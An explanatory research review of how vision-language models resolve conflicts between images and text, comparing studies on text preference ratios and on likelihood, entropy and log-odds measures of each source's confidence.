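# Does a vision-language model's confidence in text or image predict which one it follows when they disagree?

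## What does it mean for a model to follow the text or the image?

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini work this way when a user attaches a photograph to a question, as do many downloadable models, such as the LLaVA and Qwen-VL families. In most of these models, a vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, a connecting layer converts those into the language model's input format, and the language model processes them together with the text.

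The model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, based on the input and the answer so far. If the question is which green vegetable is on a pizza, the model might assign 0.80 to "pepper", 0.12 to "broccoli" and the remaining 0.08 to the rest of the vocabulary. The model then adds one token to the answer (the most probable one, in most experiments on this subject) and repeats the process until it reaches a marker that ends the answer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If "green pepper" takes two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.45.

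The text often includes more than the question. It may contain a retrieved document, a caption or the code of a web page, and any of these can contradict the image. The user sees only one answer. Researchers would like to predict which source that answer will match, and a natural candidate is the model's confidence in its answer when it has each source alone.

### Three runs and three outcomes

In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) built thousands of examples in which a picture and a passage conflict. In one example from the paper's Supplementary Material, the picture shows a pizza with green pepper on it, and the passage is a single sentence in which the pizza has broccoli florets instead.

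To find out which source a model follows, the researchers run it on the same question three times:

1. With the image only. The result is the image answer, here presumably "pepper".
2. With the passage only. The result is the text answer, "broccoli".
3. With both. The result is the joint answer.

The joint answer can match the image answer, the text answer, or neither. Deng and colleagues call the last outcome "Other", and a joint answer of "spinach" would be an example.

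The image answer is whatever the model answers from the picture alone, whether or not it is correct. If the model mistakes the pepper for spinach in the image-only run, "spinach" is the image answer, and a joint answer of "pepper" counts as following neither the image nor the text, even though it is correct. A question counts as a conflict only if the image answer and the text answer differ. The researchers compare answers by exact match, so "pepper" and "green pepper" would count as different. For the photographs, they limit this problem by asking for a single word or phrase.

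A model "follows the text" if its joint answer matches the text answer, whether or not it detected a disagreement and resolved it.

The usual summary of many such conflicts is the text preference ratio. If *p*_txt is the share of conflicts in which the joint answer matches the text and *p*_img the share in which it matches the image, then

$$\text{text preference ratio} = \frac{p_{\text{txt}}}{p_{\text{txt}} + p_{\text{img}}}$$

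If a model gives the text answer in 45 of 100 conflicts, the image answer in 15 and neither in 40, its ratio is 45 / (45 + 15), or 75%. A model that gave the text answer 75 times and the image answer 25 times would also score 75%, because the formula leaves out answers that match neither source. Most later studies use this ratio or the equivalent ratio for image answers, which leaves out the same answers.

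### "Blind faith in text"

Deng and colleagues drew 5,500 questions from four tasks. A thousand are about everyday photographs (VQAv2, which includes the pizza), a thousand are about document images (DocVQA), and a thousand are math problems with a figure (MathVista). In the other 2,500, the model sees a screenshot of a web page and has to name the brand the page belongs to.

Every question comes with three alternative passages, which makes 16,500 test items. A matching passage supports the correct answer, such as a description of the pizza with green pepper slices, and a corrupted passage supports a wrong one. The irrelevant passage for the pizza question is a biographical text about a Kentucky lawyer's schooling. For the first three tasks, the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to write matching and corrupted passages with similar sentence structure. The irrelevant passages came from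 Wikipedia. For the web pages, the researchers used the page's own HTML and corrupted it by inserting an invented brand such as "MobrisPremier". They also put a warning before the text that it might contain errors.

A check with the passages alone confirmed that they work as intended. On the photograph questions, GPT-4o scored 90% with matching passages and 18% with corrupted ones.

The researchers then tested ten models. These are their text preference ratios with corrupted passages, in percent, ordered by the result on photographs. The number after some names is the model's size in billions of parameters.

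| Model | Photographs (VQAv2) | Documents (DocVQA) | Mathematics (MathVista) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 9.6 | 3.2 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4o | 27.1 | 18.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29.2 | 37.4 | 70.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.4 | 52.1 | 80.3 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 59.4 | 57.2 | 60.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 67.6 | 82.7 | 67.6 |
| Phi3.5 | 74.1 | 40.5 | 80.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 74.4 | 86.8 | 80.8 |
| Claude Haiku | 82.7 | 47.7 | 77.4 |
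| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 85.5 | 87.8 | 84.2 |

Seven of the ten models followed the corrupted passage more often than the photograph, a pattern Deng and colleagues named "blind faith in text". LLaVA-NeXT-7B answered 79.5% of the photograph questions correctly from the image alone, but only 28.7% when a corrupted passage was added. Claude Sonnet's accuracy did not fall. These percentages describe models from 2024, which are several generations behind current ones.

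"Blind" is too strong for some of the models. Every model's ratio on photographs fell below 14% when the passages were irrelevant, so relevance to the question clearly matters. The stronger models also followed matching passages far more often than corrupted ones (69% against 27% for GPT-4o, 50% against 10% for Claude Sonnet), while LLaVA-NeXT-7B followed both 86% of the time, after rounding. Nothing in the prompt marks a passage as corrupted. GPT-4o's gap may arise because a matching passage conflicts with the model's reading of the picture mostly when that reading is wrong, and the model was probably less sure of those pictures to begin with. This explanation fits the numbers, but they are not enough to confirm it.

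Leaving out the answers that match neither source can also mislead. Qwen2-VL-7B has a ratio of only 29% on photographs, yet its accuracy there dropped from 85.5% to 50.8% when a corrupted passage came with the image. If every joint answer had matched either the text or the image, the model would have had to follow the text in at least 35% of conflicts to lose that much accuracy. Some of its joint answers must therefore have matched neither.

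Deng and colleagues attribute the bias towards text to training data. Vision-language models are built from language models, so their training data usually contain far more pure text than text paired with images. For *N* text-only examples and *M* paired ones, the researchers derive upper bounds on the model's expected error. The bound for paired input includes a penalty proportional to *N*/(*N* + *M*), and the bound for pure text includes one proportional to *M*/(*N* + *M*). Because *N* is much larger than *M*, the bound is looser for input with images. A looser bound doesn't prove a larger error, so the argument makes a text bias plausible without establishing it. The argument also suggests that nearly every model built this way should favour text, but other groups have not found that.

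### Models that lean the other way

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, paired images with false captions, such as a picture of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat", and asked four models of about 7 billion parameters to report either the image or the caption. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision were much worse at reporting the caption, because the image interfered. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL were worse at reporting the image, but only on some of the five datasets. Because the instruction names a source, the test measures how well a model can ignore the other one, which differs somewhat from the free choice that Deng and colleagues studied. Even so, some models showed what Hua and colleagues call a blind faith in the image.

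The MC² benchmark lets a model choose freely between text and image. In *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,000 conflicts between a photograph and a short passage, and human annotators checked that each source supports its own answer. The model picks between the two answers twice, with the order swapped, and the researchers discard inconsistent choices. They deliberately made the conflicts easy. Every model scores above 95% from either source alone, so a failure to understand one of them should not be mistaken for a preference. Their measure, the Vision Ratio, is one minus the text preference ratio.

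Most of the roughly twenty models leaned towards text. LLaVA1.5-7B chose the image in 13.4% of the conflicts that counted, and Qwen2-VL-7B in 16.3%. But Qwen2.5-VL-72B chose it in 78.6% and InternVL3-78B in 81.5%. Size seems to explain part of the difference, since the image share rose with size in every family tested. In InternVL3, it rose from 41.2% at 9 billion parameters to 81.5% at 78 billion. Size can't explain all of it, though, because LLaVA-OneVision-72B chose the image in only 30.1% of conflicts.

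Omni-modal models, which take audio as well as text and images, lean towards the image even more strongly. *Beyond Text-Dominance* (Yan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them on 1,000 conflicts. Each conflict combined a sentence, a picture and a sound clip from different categories, with one answer option for each source. Eight of the ten models chose the picture more than half the time. Gemini 3 Flash chose it in 82% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it in 72% and the text in 7%. The other two, Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5, chose the text in 52% of cases. When the researchers removed the sound, all ten models favoured the picture over the text.

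So vision-language models do not all share a preference for text. Individual models don't seem to have fixed preferences either. Qwen2-VL-7B followed the text in 29% of decided conflicts on the photographs of Deng and colleagues, and in 84% on those of Zhang, Ma and colleagues. LLaVA-OneVision tended to follow the image in the caption test, but its 7-billion-parameter version followed the text in about three quarters of the MC² conflicts.

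Differences in procedure could account for some of these reversals, because choosing between two options is a different task from answering an open question. But reversals also occur within single studies. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) scored one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, in the same way on several datasets. The model leaned towards the image on documents and towards the text on real-world scenes. In *Which Source Wins?* (Ghosh, Gupta and Wang, 2026), the newer GPT-5.6-Luna followed the text in 60 to 66% of decided conflicts between a typed arithmetic problem and one rendered as an image. When a chart conflicted with a written report, it almost always followed the chart, and even when the chart was slightly blurred, it gave the report's answer in only 3.5% of decided cases.

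Datasets seem to differ partly in how difficult they are. *Mixed Signals* (Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka, 2025) measured the gap between image-following and text-following answers for five models on five tasks. The gap ranged from 56.8 percentage points in favour of the image to 74.4 in favour of the text. Within a task, the models' preference often changed with the complexity of the question. When asked to find the roots of a polynomial from a formula and a conflicting graph, they relied heavily on the formula for straight lines and increasingly on the graph from degree two upwards. When asked whether two points in a network are connected, they followed the written table of connections for small networks, but most relied on the drawing alone for networks of 32 or more links. In both cases the text takes more work to process as the problem grows. The models' certainty about the text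 may well fall at the same time, but complexity is only a proxy for certainty, and the pattern was less clear on the science questions, where the models made many plain errors.

In *When Modalities Conflict*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran six models on one dataset and kept only the questions that a model answered correctly from the image alone and from the text alone. The LLaVA models still mostly followed the text, and the Qwen-VL models mostly followed the image. They object to the earlier work because models can answer correctly with very different degrees of confidence. For example, two models might both answer "pepper" from the picture and "broccoli" from the passage, but one gives "pepper" a probability of 0.98 and "broccoli" 0.55, while the other has these figures reversed. Both would pass the filter and the 95% test of MC², but if they answer differently when given the picture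 and passage together, they need not differ in their preference for images or text. Similarly, if most of a dataset's pictures are clear and most of its passages are roundabout, a model with no preference may well appear to favor images.

A ratio taken over a whole dataset therefore combines how sure the model was of each source with which source it favors when it is equally sure of both. Separating the two requires measuring the model's certainty about each source on each question.

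## How is confidence in each source measured?

The three main studies all compute a model's confidence in each source from its answer probabilities when it is given only that source, either the image or the passage. They use different parts of those probabilities, so a model can look confident in a source by one measure and unsure by another.

### The likelihood of the answer

Deng and colleagues use the probability of the answer that the model actually gives. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities because they have more factors to multiply, so the researchers take the *n*-th root of the product, where *n* is the number of tokens:

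$$\text{certainty} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n)^{1/n}$$

Suppose a model gets only the picture of the pizza and answers "green pepper", with a probability of 0.4 for "green" and then 0.9 for "pepper". The whole answer has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and a certainty of √0.36 = 0.6, the same certainty as a one-token answer with probability 0.6.

The researchers compute one such value for the image answer and one for the text answer. They then sort the cases into three equal groups by image certainty, and again by text certainty. "Low" certainty means the lowest third of cases, so the probabilities in that group may still be fairly high.

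Taking the root can hide a single low-probability token. If nine tokens of a ten-token invoice number have a probability of 0.99 and the tenth has 0.2, the certainty is still 0.84, although the number is probably wrong. *Functional Entropy* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in AI-written code, lists the lowest token probability as an alternative measure, which would be 0.2 here. The two measures differ little for one-word answers about photographs.

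### The spread of the probabilities

The answer's likelihood also leaves out where the rest of the probability goes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues include it by computing the entropy of the answer token over the model's whole vocabulary:

$$H = -\sum_{y} p(y) \log p(y)$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. If "pepper" has 0.6 and "broccoli" has the other 0.4, the entropy is 0.67 (with natural logarithms). If forty tokens share the other 0.4 equally, it is 2.15. The likelihood of "pepper" is 0.6 in both cases.

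To test whether entropy tracks difficulty, the researchers made pictures of colored shapes, ranging from a single shape to a tiny one among seventy others. The passages ranged from a plain statement that the square is blue to a comparison of its color with a morpho butterfly's wings. Average entropy rose with difficulty. For LLaVA-v1.6-7B, it rose from about 0.25 on the easiest pictures to over 1.5 on the hardest. This is good evidence that entropy tracks difficulty on average, but weaker evidence that it does so in any individual case.

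The researchers then combine the text-only entropy *H*_t and the image-only entropy *H*_v into the relative uncertainty:

$$\Delta H_{\text{rel}} = \frac{2(H_t - H_v)}{H_t + H_v}$$

Relative uncertainty lies between −2 and 2, and is negative when the model is surer of the text. With entropies of 0.2 for the text and 0.6 for the image, it is 2 × (−0.4) / 0.8 = −1. With entropies of 0.01 and 0.03, it is also −1, although the model gives each answer a probability above 99%. Relative uncertainty depends only on the ratio of the two entropies, so it can be the same for a model that is sure of both sources and one that is unsure of both.

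Zhang and colleagues partly address this by splitting their cases at the median of the summed entropies. The relation between relative uncertainty and the model's choice had the same direction in both halves. But the split is coarse, and the model isn't necessarily very unsure of either source in a case just above the median.

### The odds between two answers

Barua and colleagues fix two candidate answers in advance, one for the text (*a*_T) and one for the image (*a*_V). Instead of letting the model write, they insert each candidate in the place of the reply and read off the probabilities of its tokens. The score of a candidate *A* with *L* tokens is the average log-probability

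$$\ell(A) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_i$$

and the log-odds are the difference ℓ(*a*_T) − ℓ(*a*_V). Each score is simply the logarithm of the likelihood that Deng and colleagues use. The difference is that both candidates get a score in every run, whichever answer the model would have given.

There are four runs, because the researchers add one with the question alone. Suppose the probabilities for the pizza are as follows:

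- With the question only, "broccoli" has 0.3 and "pepper" 0.2, so the log-odds are log(0.3/0.2) = 0.4.
- With the passage, they have 0.90 and 0.03, and the log-odds are 3.4.
- With the image, they have 0.12 and 0.80, and the log-odds are −1.9.

The passage moves the log-odds by 3.0 towards "broccoli", and the image moves them by 2.3 towards "pepper". Each shift is that source's evidence strength.

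Subtracting the question-only value matters when the model would have guessed the answer from the question alone. A model may be 95% sure that a banana in a photograph is yellow, and 93% sure without the photograph. Likelihood and entropy would both suggest high confidence in the image, even though it contributed almost nothing. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives some evidence that this happens. It examined the fifth of answers that depended least on the image. On HallusionBench, a test of visual errors, 25 to 30% of these answers were wrong despite above-median token probability for most models.

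Log-odds ignore every answer except the two candidates. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same log-odds as 0.0009 and 0.0001, though in the second case the model would almost certainly give neither answer.

Averaging over tokens can also reverse which answer scores higher. Suppose "broccoli" is one token with probability 0.5, and "green pepper" is two tokens with probabilities 0.4 and 0.9. "Green pepper" is less likely overall, at 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, but its averaged score is √0.36 = 0.6, which is higher than 0.5. Barua and colleagues acknowledge that their scores only approximate true log-odds. They checked the scores by giving each model both sources, with both answers as options, and letting it reason before choosing. They discarded choices that changed when the options were swapped. The remaining choices agreed with the log-odds in 75 to 82% of cases. Agreement was 82 to 94% in the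 third of cases with log-odds furthest from zero, but only 63 to 69% in the third closest to zero. Log-odds near zero are therefore a weak predictor of the answer a user would see.

### Which cases count as conflicts

The studies also differ in which cases they keep.

| Study | Measure | What it captures | What it misses | Cases kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Likelihood of the answer | How probable the model's own answer is | Where the remaining probability goes | All cases where the image answer and text answer differ |
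| Zhang and colleagues | Entropy and relative uncertainty | How spread out the probabilities are, and for which source more so | Whether the model is sure or unsure of both | In the main analysis, only cases where both answers are correct |
| Barua and colleagues | Log-odds between two answers | How far a source favors one candidate over the other | All other answers | All constructed answer pairs |

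If a model mistakes the pepper for spinach when given only the image, Deng and colleagues would count a conflict between "spinach" and "broccoli". Zhang and colleagues would drop the case, and Barua and colleagues would still compare "pepper" with "broccoli".

Dropping wrong answers makes the cases cleaner, but it probably also removes many in which the model is unsure, since a model is wrong more often when it is unsure. Zhang and colleagues' main analysis therefore probably includes few cases where the model is very unsure of both sources.

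Keeping every constructed pair has the opposite drawback, because the model may not favor the answer a source is meant to support, even when it sees that source alone. Barua and colleagues took most of their passages from the benchmark of Deng and colleagues and had Gemini 3 Flash extract the answer that each passage supports. Given the passage alone, the models favored that answer, as measured by log-odds, in 92 to 96% of examples. Given the image alone, they favored the benchmark's image answer in only 69 to 91%, with the lowest figure for Gemma3-4B on real-world scenes.

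These selections favor different kinds of cases, though I wouldn't call any of them wrong. A pattern that appears in all three studies is less likely to be an artifact of one measure or filter.

### Wording can distort the numbers

Token probabilities depend on spelling as well as meaning. Gemma3, a model family from Google, tends to begin a reply with a capital letter. Barua and colleagues found that it would write "No" while giving the candidate "no" a probability near zero. They gave Gemma3-4B both sources in 90 examples and added the probabilities of the two candidate answers at the first token where the answers differ. The median sum was about 3 in 100 million. When they started the reply with "The answer is", the median rose to 0.595.

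Without those three words, the log-odds would have compared two answers that the model was almost certain not to write in that form. The researchers used this prefix in every Gemma3 run except the question-only run, where they used "Based on my prior knowledge, the answer is". Some of Gemma3's measured evidence strength could therefore come from the change of prefix.

A related problem is that entropy can overstate a model's uncertainty about its answer. "Pepper" and "pepper" can be different tokens, and an even split between them has an entropy of 0.69, the same as an even split between "pepper" and "broccoli".

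The measured likelihood of an answer also depends on the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five models on four text-only question-answering datasets, using the same likelihood measure as Deng and colleagues. They kept each answer fixed and changed only the prompt. The prompt that originally produced the answer asked for a best guess and a probability. The average likelihood was 0.732 after that prompt and 0.149 after the question alone.

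The prompt changed how answers ranked by likelihood, as well as the scale of the likelihoods. The chance that a correct answer had a higher likelihood than a wrong one rose from 57% to 76%, mostly because of an added instruction to give only a short guess.

The conflict studies ask for short answers, at least for photographs and colored shapes, which should help. But wording could still affect the log-odds when the scored answer isn't in the model's own words. When Kim and Kang kept the prompt that had produced the model's answer but scored the dataset's reference answer instead, the likelihood fell by 0.458 on average. Part of that fall comes from questions where the model had given a different answer, not just different wording.

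### Do the probabilities reflect what the model believes?

A confidence score can be valid because it matches how often the model is right, or because it reflects something inside the model that influences what it does. The second kind of validity matters more for predicting which source a model follows, since a model with unwarranted confidence in a blurred picture may still follow the picture.

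The best evidence that the probabilities are connected to behavior comes from text-only questions. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked four models 1,000 four-option questions and recorded the probability each model gave its chosen answer. They then asked the same questions with an extra option to abstain. The earlier probabilities predicted when a model would abstain better than question difficulty did. For GPT-4o, a 0.1 increase in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points.

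The researchers also changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They calculated the average difference in activity between high-confidence and low-confidence cases, then added or subtracted it while the model answered. The model abstained 66.5% of the time at the strongest low-confidence setting and 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting. Some effect on abstaining is unsurprising, because they had defined high confidence by the gap between the best answer and the option to abstain. Choosing whether to answer is also a different decision from choosing between a picture and a passage.

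Raw probabilities can be far too extreme as estimates of accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues had to divide GPT-4o's raw scores by 4.1 before converting them to probabilities so that its confidence matched its accuracy. In a choice between two options, that correction lowers 99% to about 75% and 90% to about 63%.

Correcting for overconfidence has a large effect on relative uncertainty. If a model is 99% sure of the text and 90% sure of the image, with two options each time, its relative uncertainty is −1.4 before the correction and −0.17 after. The sign is the same, but the size depends heavily on how overconfident the model is, so comparing values between models is risky.

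Token probabilities may also barely fall when an image becomes unreadable. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested two models of about 2 billion parameters on 100 food photographs with four answer options. In severe low light, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, but its average token probability fell by only 0.057. A study that darkens images to lower a model's confidence in them therefore has to check that the confidence fell.

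### Confidence stated in words

Asking the model how sure it is would be simpler, but seems less reliable than using its token probabilities. In Ferdous's tests, Qwen2-VL-2B stated an average confidence of 87 to 90% under every lighting, blur and compression setting, including the one where it was right 22% of the time. In most settings, its stated confidence was little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its token probabilities ranked a correct answer above a wrong one more than 90% of the time in most settings. Some of these figures are based on very few errors, with only one on the unaltered photographs.

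The confidence a model states seems to be largely a different quantity from the probabilities of its answer's tokens. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that these probabilities explained 4.9% of the variance in the confidence the model stated in the same run.

Stated confidence can also be insensitive to the model's description of the image. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-VL-4B describe an image, reason and answer, and then replaced the description with a different one. In about 40% of comparisons, the model's probabilities for the possible confidence ratings hardly changed. This share was 82 to 90% in a version whose training had brought stated confidence much closer to accuracy on average.

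Token probabilities aren't always a better measure of confidence than the confidence a model states. In Kim and Kang's experiments, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than likelihoods measured after a bare question, but worse than likelihoods measured after the original prompt. Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence helped predict abstention even after accounting for token probabilities. They conclude that both measures capture only part of a richer internal state. If so, the certainty measures used in conflict studies probably miss part of what influences which source a model follows.

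### Access to the probabilities

All three measures require token probabilities, which companies don't always provide. The likelihood of the answer requires only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. Entropy requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, and log-odds require the probability of each candidate the researchers choose, however unlikely.

Some services return probabilities for only the most probable tokens. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) requested the top 20 at each position and could not determine how much probability went to answers outside that list. Zhang et al. and Barua et al. used downloadable models, which make every token's probability available.

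Confidence is also harder to measure when a model reasons before answering. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) notes that the probabilities at the first token of a response do not measure the probability of the answer at the end. Reading the probabilities at the final answer doesn't fully solve this, because the reasoning may already have led to one option by then. A model could give "pepper" a probability near 1 after one chain of reasoning and "broccoli" a probability near 1 after another. Running the model many times and counting the answers would capture that uncertainty, but it would take much more compute.

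## Does the surer source usually win?

Vision-language models follow a source more often when their confidence in it is higher relative to the other source. Deng and colleagues found this by sorting conflicts they already had, while Zhang and colleagues found it by gradually making pictures and passages harder.

If a model had a fixed preference, a plot of its text preference ratio against relative uncertainty would be a flat line. If it always followed the surer source, it would follow the text 100% of the time when relative uncertainty is below zero and 0% of the time when it is above zero.

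### Sorting conflicts by certainty

Deng and colleagues divided the cases into three groups by image certainty and three by text certainty, forming a grid of nine cells. In each cell, they measured how often the joint answer matched the image answer, the text answer or neither.

When certainty was high for one source and low for the other, the models favored the answer from the more certain source. If a model is nearly certain of "broccoli" from the passage but unsure what a dark photograph of the pizza shows, it will probably answer "broccoli". A model with blind faith in text would favor the text answer even when text certainty was low and image certainty was high. When both were low, the models often gave neither answer.

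The paper does not say which models or types of passage the grid covers. The grid presumably uses the VQAv2 photographs, since results in that part of the paper do unless otherwise noted.

The type of passage could matter a lot. If the grid includes irrelevant passages, then in some of the cases with low text certainty, the model had to guess the vegetable on a pizza from a lawyer's biography. When the model also had the picture, it would follow the picture because the biography has nothing to do with pizza. The passage's irrelevance would then explain both the low text certainty and the model's choice.

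Pooling several models could also produce the pattern. Suppose one model is very sure of its image answers and nearly always follows the image, while another is unsure of its image answers and nearly always follows the text. A grid that combines them would show more image answers where image certainty is high, even if neither model's choice depends on its certainty in the particular case.

Even with one model and one type of passage, the questions in different cells may differ in more than certainty. For example, a model that has learned that bananas are usually yellow may be less certain of "purple" when a passage says so, and may answer "yellow" when it is also given a picture of a yellow banana. This would count as a more certain image winning over a less certain text, even if the picture contributed almost nothing. A better test would keep the question and both answers the same and change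 only how hard one of the sources is to read.

### Making one source harder

Zhang and colleagues built such a test from their pictures of colored shapes. The model gets a picture containing, for example, one triangle, along with a passage that implies the triangle is a different color. It has to give the triangle's color in one word. The problems come in 400 groups. Within a group, the shape in question and the two conflicting colors stay the same, but there are 14 pictures of increasing difficulty and three kinds of passage. That makes 42 combinations per group and 16,800 in total.

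The easiest picture shows only the triangle, and the next four add one to four other shapes. From the sixth picture on, the image is smaller (224 × 224 pixels instead of 800 × 600) and contains at least seven other shapes, many of which overlap the triangle. In the hardest pictures, the triangle takes up 4 to 6% of the image.

The passages become harder by requiring more inference:

| Kind of passage | Example | What the model has to do |
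|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | The triangle is blue. | Read the color |
| Two linked statements | The triangle has the same color as a pentagon. The pentagon is blue. | Connect the statements |
| Indirect clue | The triangle has the same color as a morpho butterfly's wings. | Recall a fact that isn't in the passage |

The surrounding shapes never have either of the two answer colors, so they never accidentally support the passage's answer. Each of the six colors is the image answer in 66 or 67 groups and the text answer in 66 or 67, so a model's bias toward the word "red" would not look like a preference for one source. Using shapes also largely avoids the banana problem, because triangles aren't strongly associated with any one color.

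Entropy rose with difficulty most clearly for the pictures. For both pictures and passages, it ranged from near zero to over 1.75. Equal probability on all six colors would give an entropy of 1.79 (with natural logarithms), so the highest values are close to pure guessing. The models also differed as one would expect, with Qwen2.5-VL having the lowest entropy and LLaVA-1.5-13B generally having lower entropy on the pictures than the 7-billion-parameter version.

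Because the ranges are similar, the researchers could create conflicts where the text is much easier, where the picture is much easier, and many in between. However, the main analysis leaves out wrong answers, which probably excludes most of the cases near the top of the entropy range.

The researchers ran six models from the LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen-VL families. In the remaining cases, most models tended to have negative relative uncertainty, meaning they were usually less uncertain about the text than the image. This alone can't explain why the LLaVA models mostly followed the text while the Qwen-VL models mostly followed the image, because most of the models had a similar mix of cases.

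But when the researchers plotted the text preference ratio against relative uncertainty, the ratio for all six models was highest where the model was much surer of the text, and it fell smoothly as the text became harder relative to the picture. The LLaVA models leaned towards text overall, but they still followed the picture more often as the text became harder. The Qwen-VL models followed the text more often when it was much easier than the picture.

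Suppose a model has an entropy of 0.3 for one picture of the triangle, 0.1 for the direct statement, 0.3 for the two linked statements and 0.9 for the indirect clue. Relative uncertainty would then be −1, 0 and 1 for the three passages. According to the curve, the model should become less likely to answer "blue" from one passage to the next, even though the picture, the question and the two candidate colors stay the same.

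Zhang and colleagues give one real example of this kind, pairing a single picture with each of the three passages. The model clearly favored the text answer after the direct statement and the image answer after the indirect clue. After the two linked statements, it was nearly evenly split between the two answers. One example proves little, but it shows the same change as the curves, which cover thousands of conflicts.

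All six models' curves slope gradually, so no model has a fixed preference or always follows the surer source. If a model always followed the surer source, its curve would drop suddenly at zero. The curves cross 50% at different values of relative uncertainty, so a model can follow the source it is slightly less sure of.

### Does the pattern hold elsewhere?

The researchers repeated the analysis in several ways. They found the same direction in the low-entropy and high-entropy halves of the cases, and the curves crossed 50% at nearly the same point in both halves.

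Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the exact wording mattered, because the passages follow templates and a model might respond to a familiar sentence pattern rather than to the passage's difficulty. They had Qwen-Plus, a language model from Alibaba, rephrase the prompts while keeping the facts and the number of reasoning steps. The ratio still fell as relative uncertainty rose.

The ratio also fell on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with cubes, spheres and cylinders made of rubber or metal. The test used 300 groups of four pictures for questions about an object's shape and another 300 for questions about its material. The pictures in each group range from a large target among three or four objects to a small one among ten or more. Some of the passages are harder because the model has to work out which object is to the left of another before it can tell what the target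 is made of.

CLEVR's scenes are still artificial, and the researchers graded its passages from direct to indirect. The MC² benchmark is a more demanding check because it pairs photographs with short passages that other researchers wrote for a different purpose. Zhang and colleagues used four of its tasks, which cover colors, objects, attributes and positions, and the ratio fell in all four.

MC² does not vary the difficulty of its sources step by step, so this check sorts existing cases, as Deng and colleagues' grid does. Its conflicts are also deliberately easy, and the models are probably quite sure of both answers in most of them. Relative uncertainty would then mostly compare a very confident answer with a slightly less confident one, yet it still tracks which source the model follows.

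The result does not seem to depend on using entropy to measure certainty. *Beyond Fixed Biases*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports the same decline and finds that it also holds with other measures of uncertainty. This is probably a later version of Zhang and colleagues' paper, since the abstracts and frameworks are so similar, so it shouldn't count as an independent replication.

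Independent evidence supports the direction of the effect. In *Beyond Modality Preference*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B conflicting pictures and passages, then blurred the pictures. With the original pictures, the model gave the image answer in 47% of cases and the text answer in 42%. With the strongest blur, these figures were 3% and 85%. In tests of four other models on photographs and documents, Barua and colleagues also found that preferences shifted smoothly towards the more reliable source when they degraded pictures or passages.

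In Pan and colleagues' results, the model's accuracy on the picture alone was also a poor predictor of which source it followed. The mildest blur lowered that accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points, from 85.4% to 84.1%, but the share of conflicts in which the model gave the image answer fell by 7.25 points. With the strongest blur, the model still answered 65% of the questions correctly from the picture alone, yet it almost never gave the image answer when a passage contradicted the picture.

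Pan and colleagues' result is strong evidence that models shift away from a degraded source, but only indirect evidence that falling certainty is the reason. Blur may lower the model's certainty before it changes the answer, though Pan and colleagues report accuracy rather than certainty for the blurred pictures. Ferdous's low-light tests showed that token probabilities can fall very little even when accuracy collapses.

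### Is it a law?

Zhang and colleagues call the falling curve a "universal law". *Beyond Fixed Biases* uses "trend" and "regularity", which fit the evidence better.

One reason for caution is that the curve is largely untested on the commercial models that most people use, because entropy over the whole vocabulary is hard to obtain for them. All six models in the paper are open, and the LLaVA models whose sizes it gives have 7 or 13 billion parameters. Pan and colleagues and Barua and colleagues add newer models, but these are also open and mostly small.

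The main dataset is also far from ordinary use. Researchers can control almost everything about colored shapes, but few people ask a model about the color of a triangle among 70 other shapes. The MC² results make it less likely that the decline is limited to such pictures, but they don't show that it would be equally steep for a long report with a chart, or for a web page.

A more serious problem is that the harder passages are also less explicit. "The triangle is blue" directly contradicts the picture, while the clue about the butterfly doesn't name a color. A model that tends to repeat color words from its prompt would answer "blue" more often after the direct statement, even if its certainty played no part in the choice. Its text-only entropy would also be lower after the direct statement, because that passage is easier. The curve would then fall because of copying, but the fall would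 look like an effect of certainty.

The same difficulty arises if models give more weight to plain assertions than to hints, because they would then be responding to how the passage presents its answer rather than to how sure they are of it. Such a policy would still be sensible, since someone who writes "the triangle is blue" commits to a claim more clearly than someone who compares the triangle to a butterfly.

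The 14 levels of picture difficulty could separate the two explanations. If the passage is always the direct statement, its explicitness stays constant, so any decline must come from the picture. The main curve, however, combines all three kinds of passage. Pan and colleagues did keep the passage fixed while blurring the picture, and the model still moved sharply towards the text. Explicitness is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, although it may make Zhang and colleagues' curves steeper than certainty alone would.

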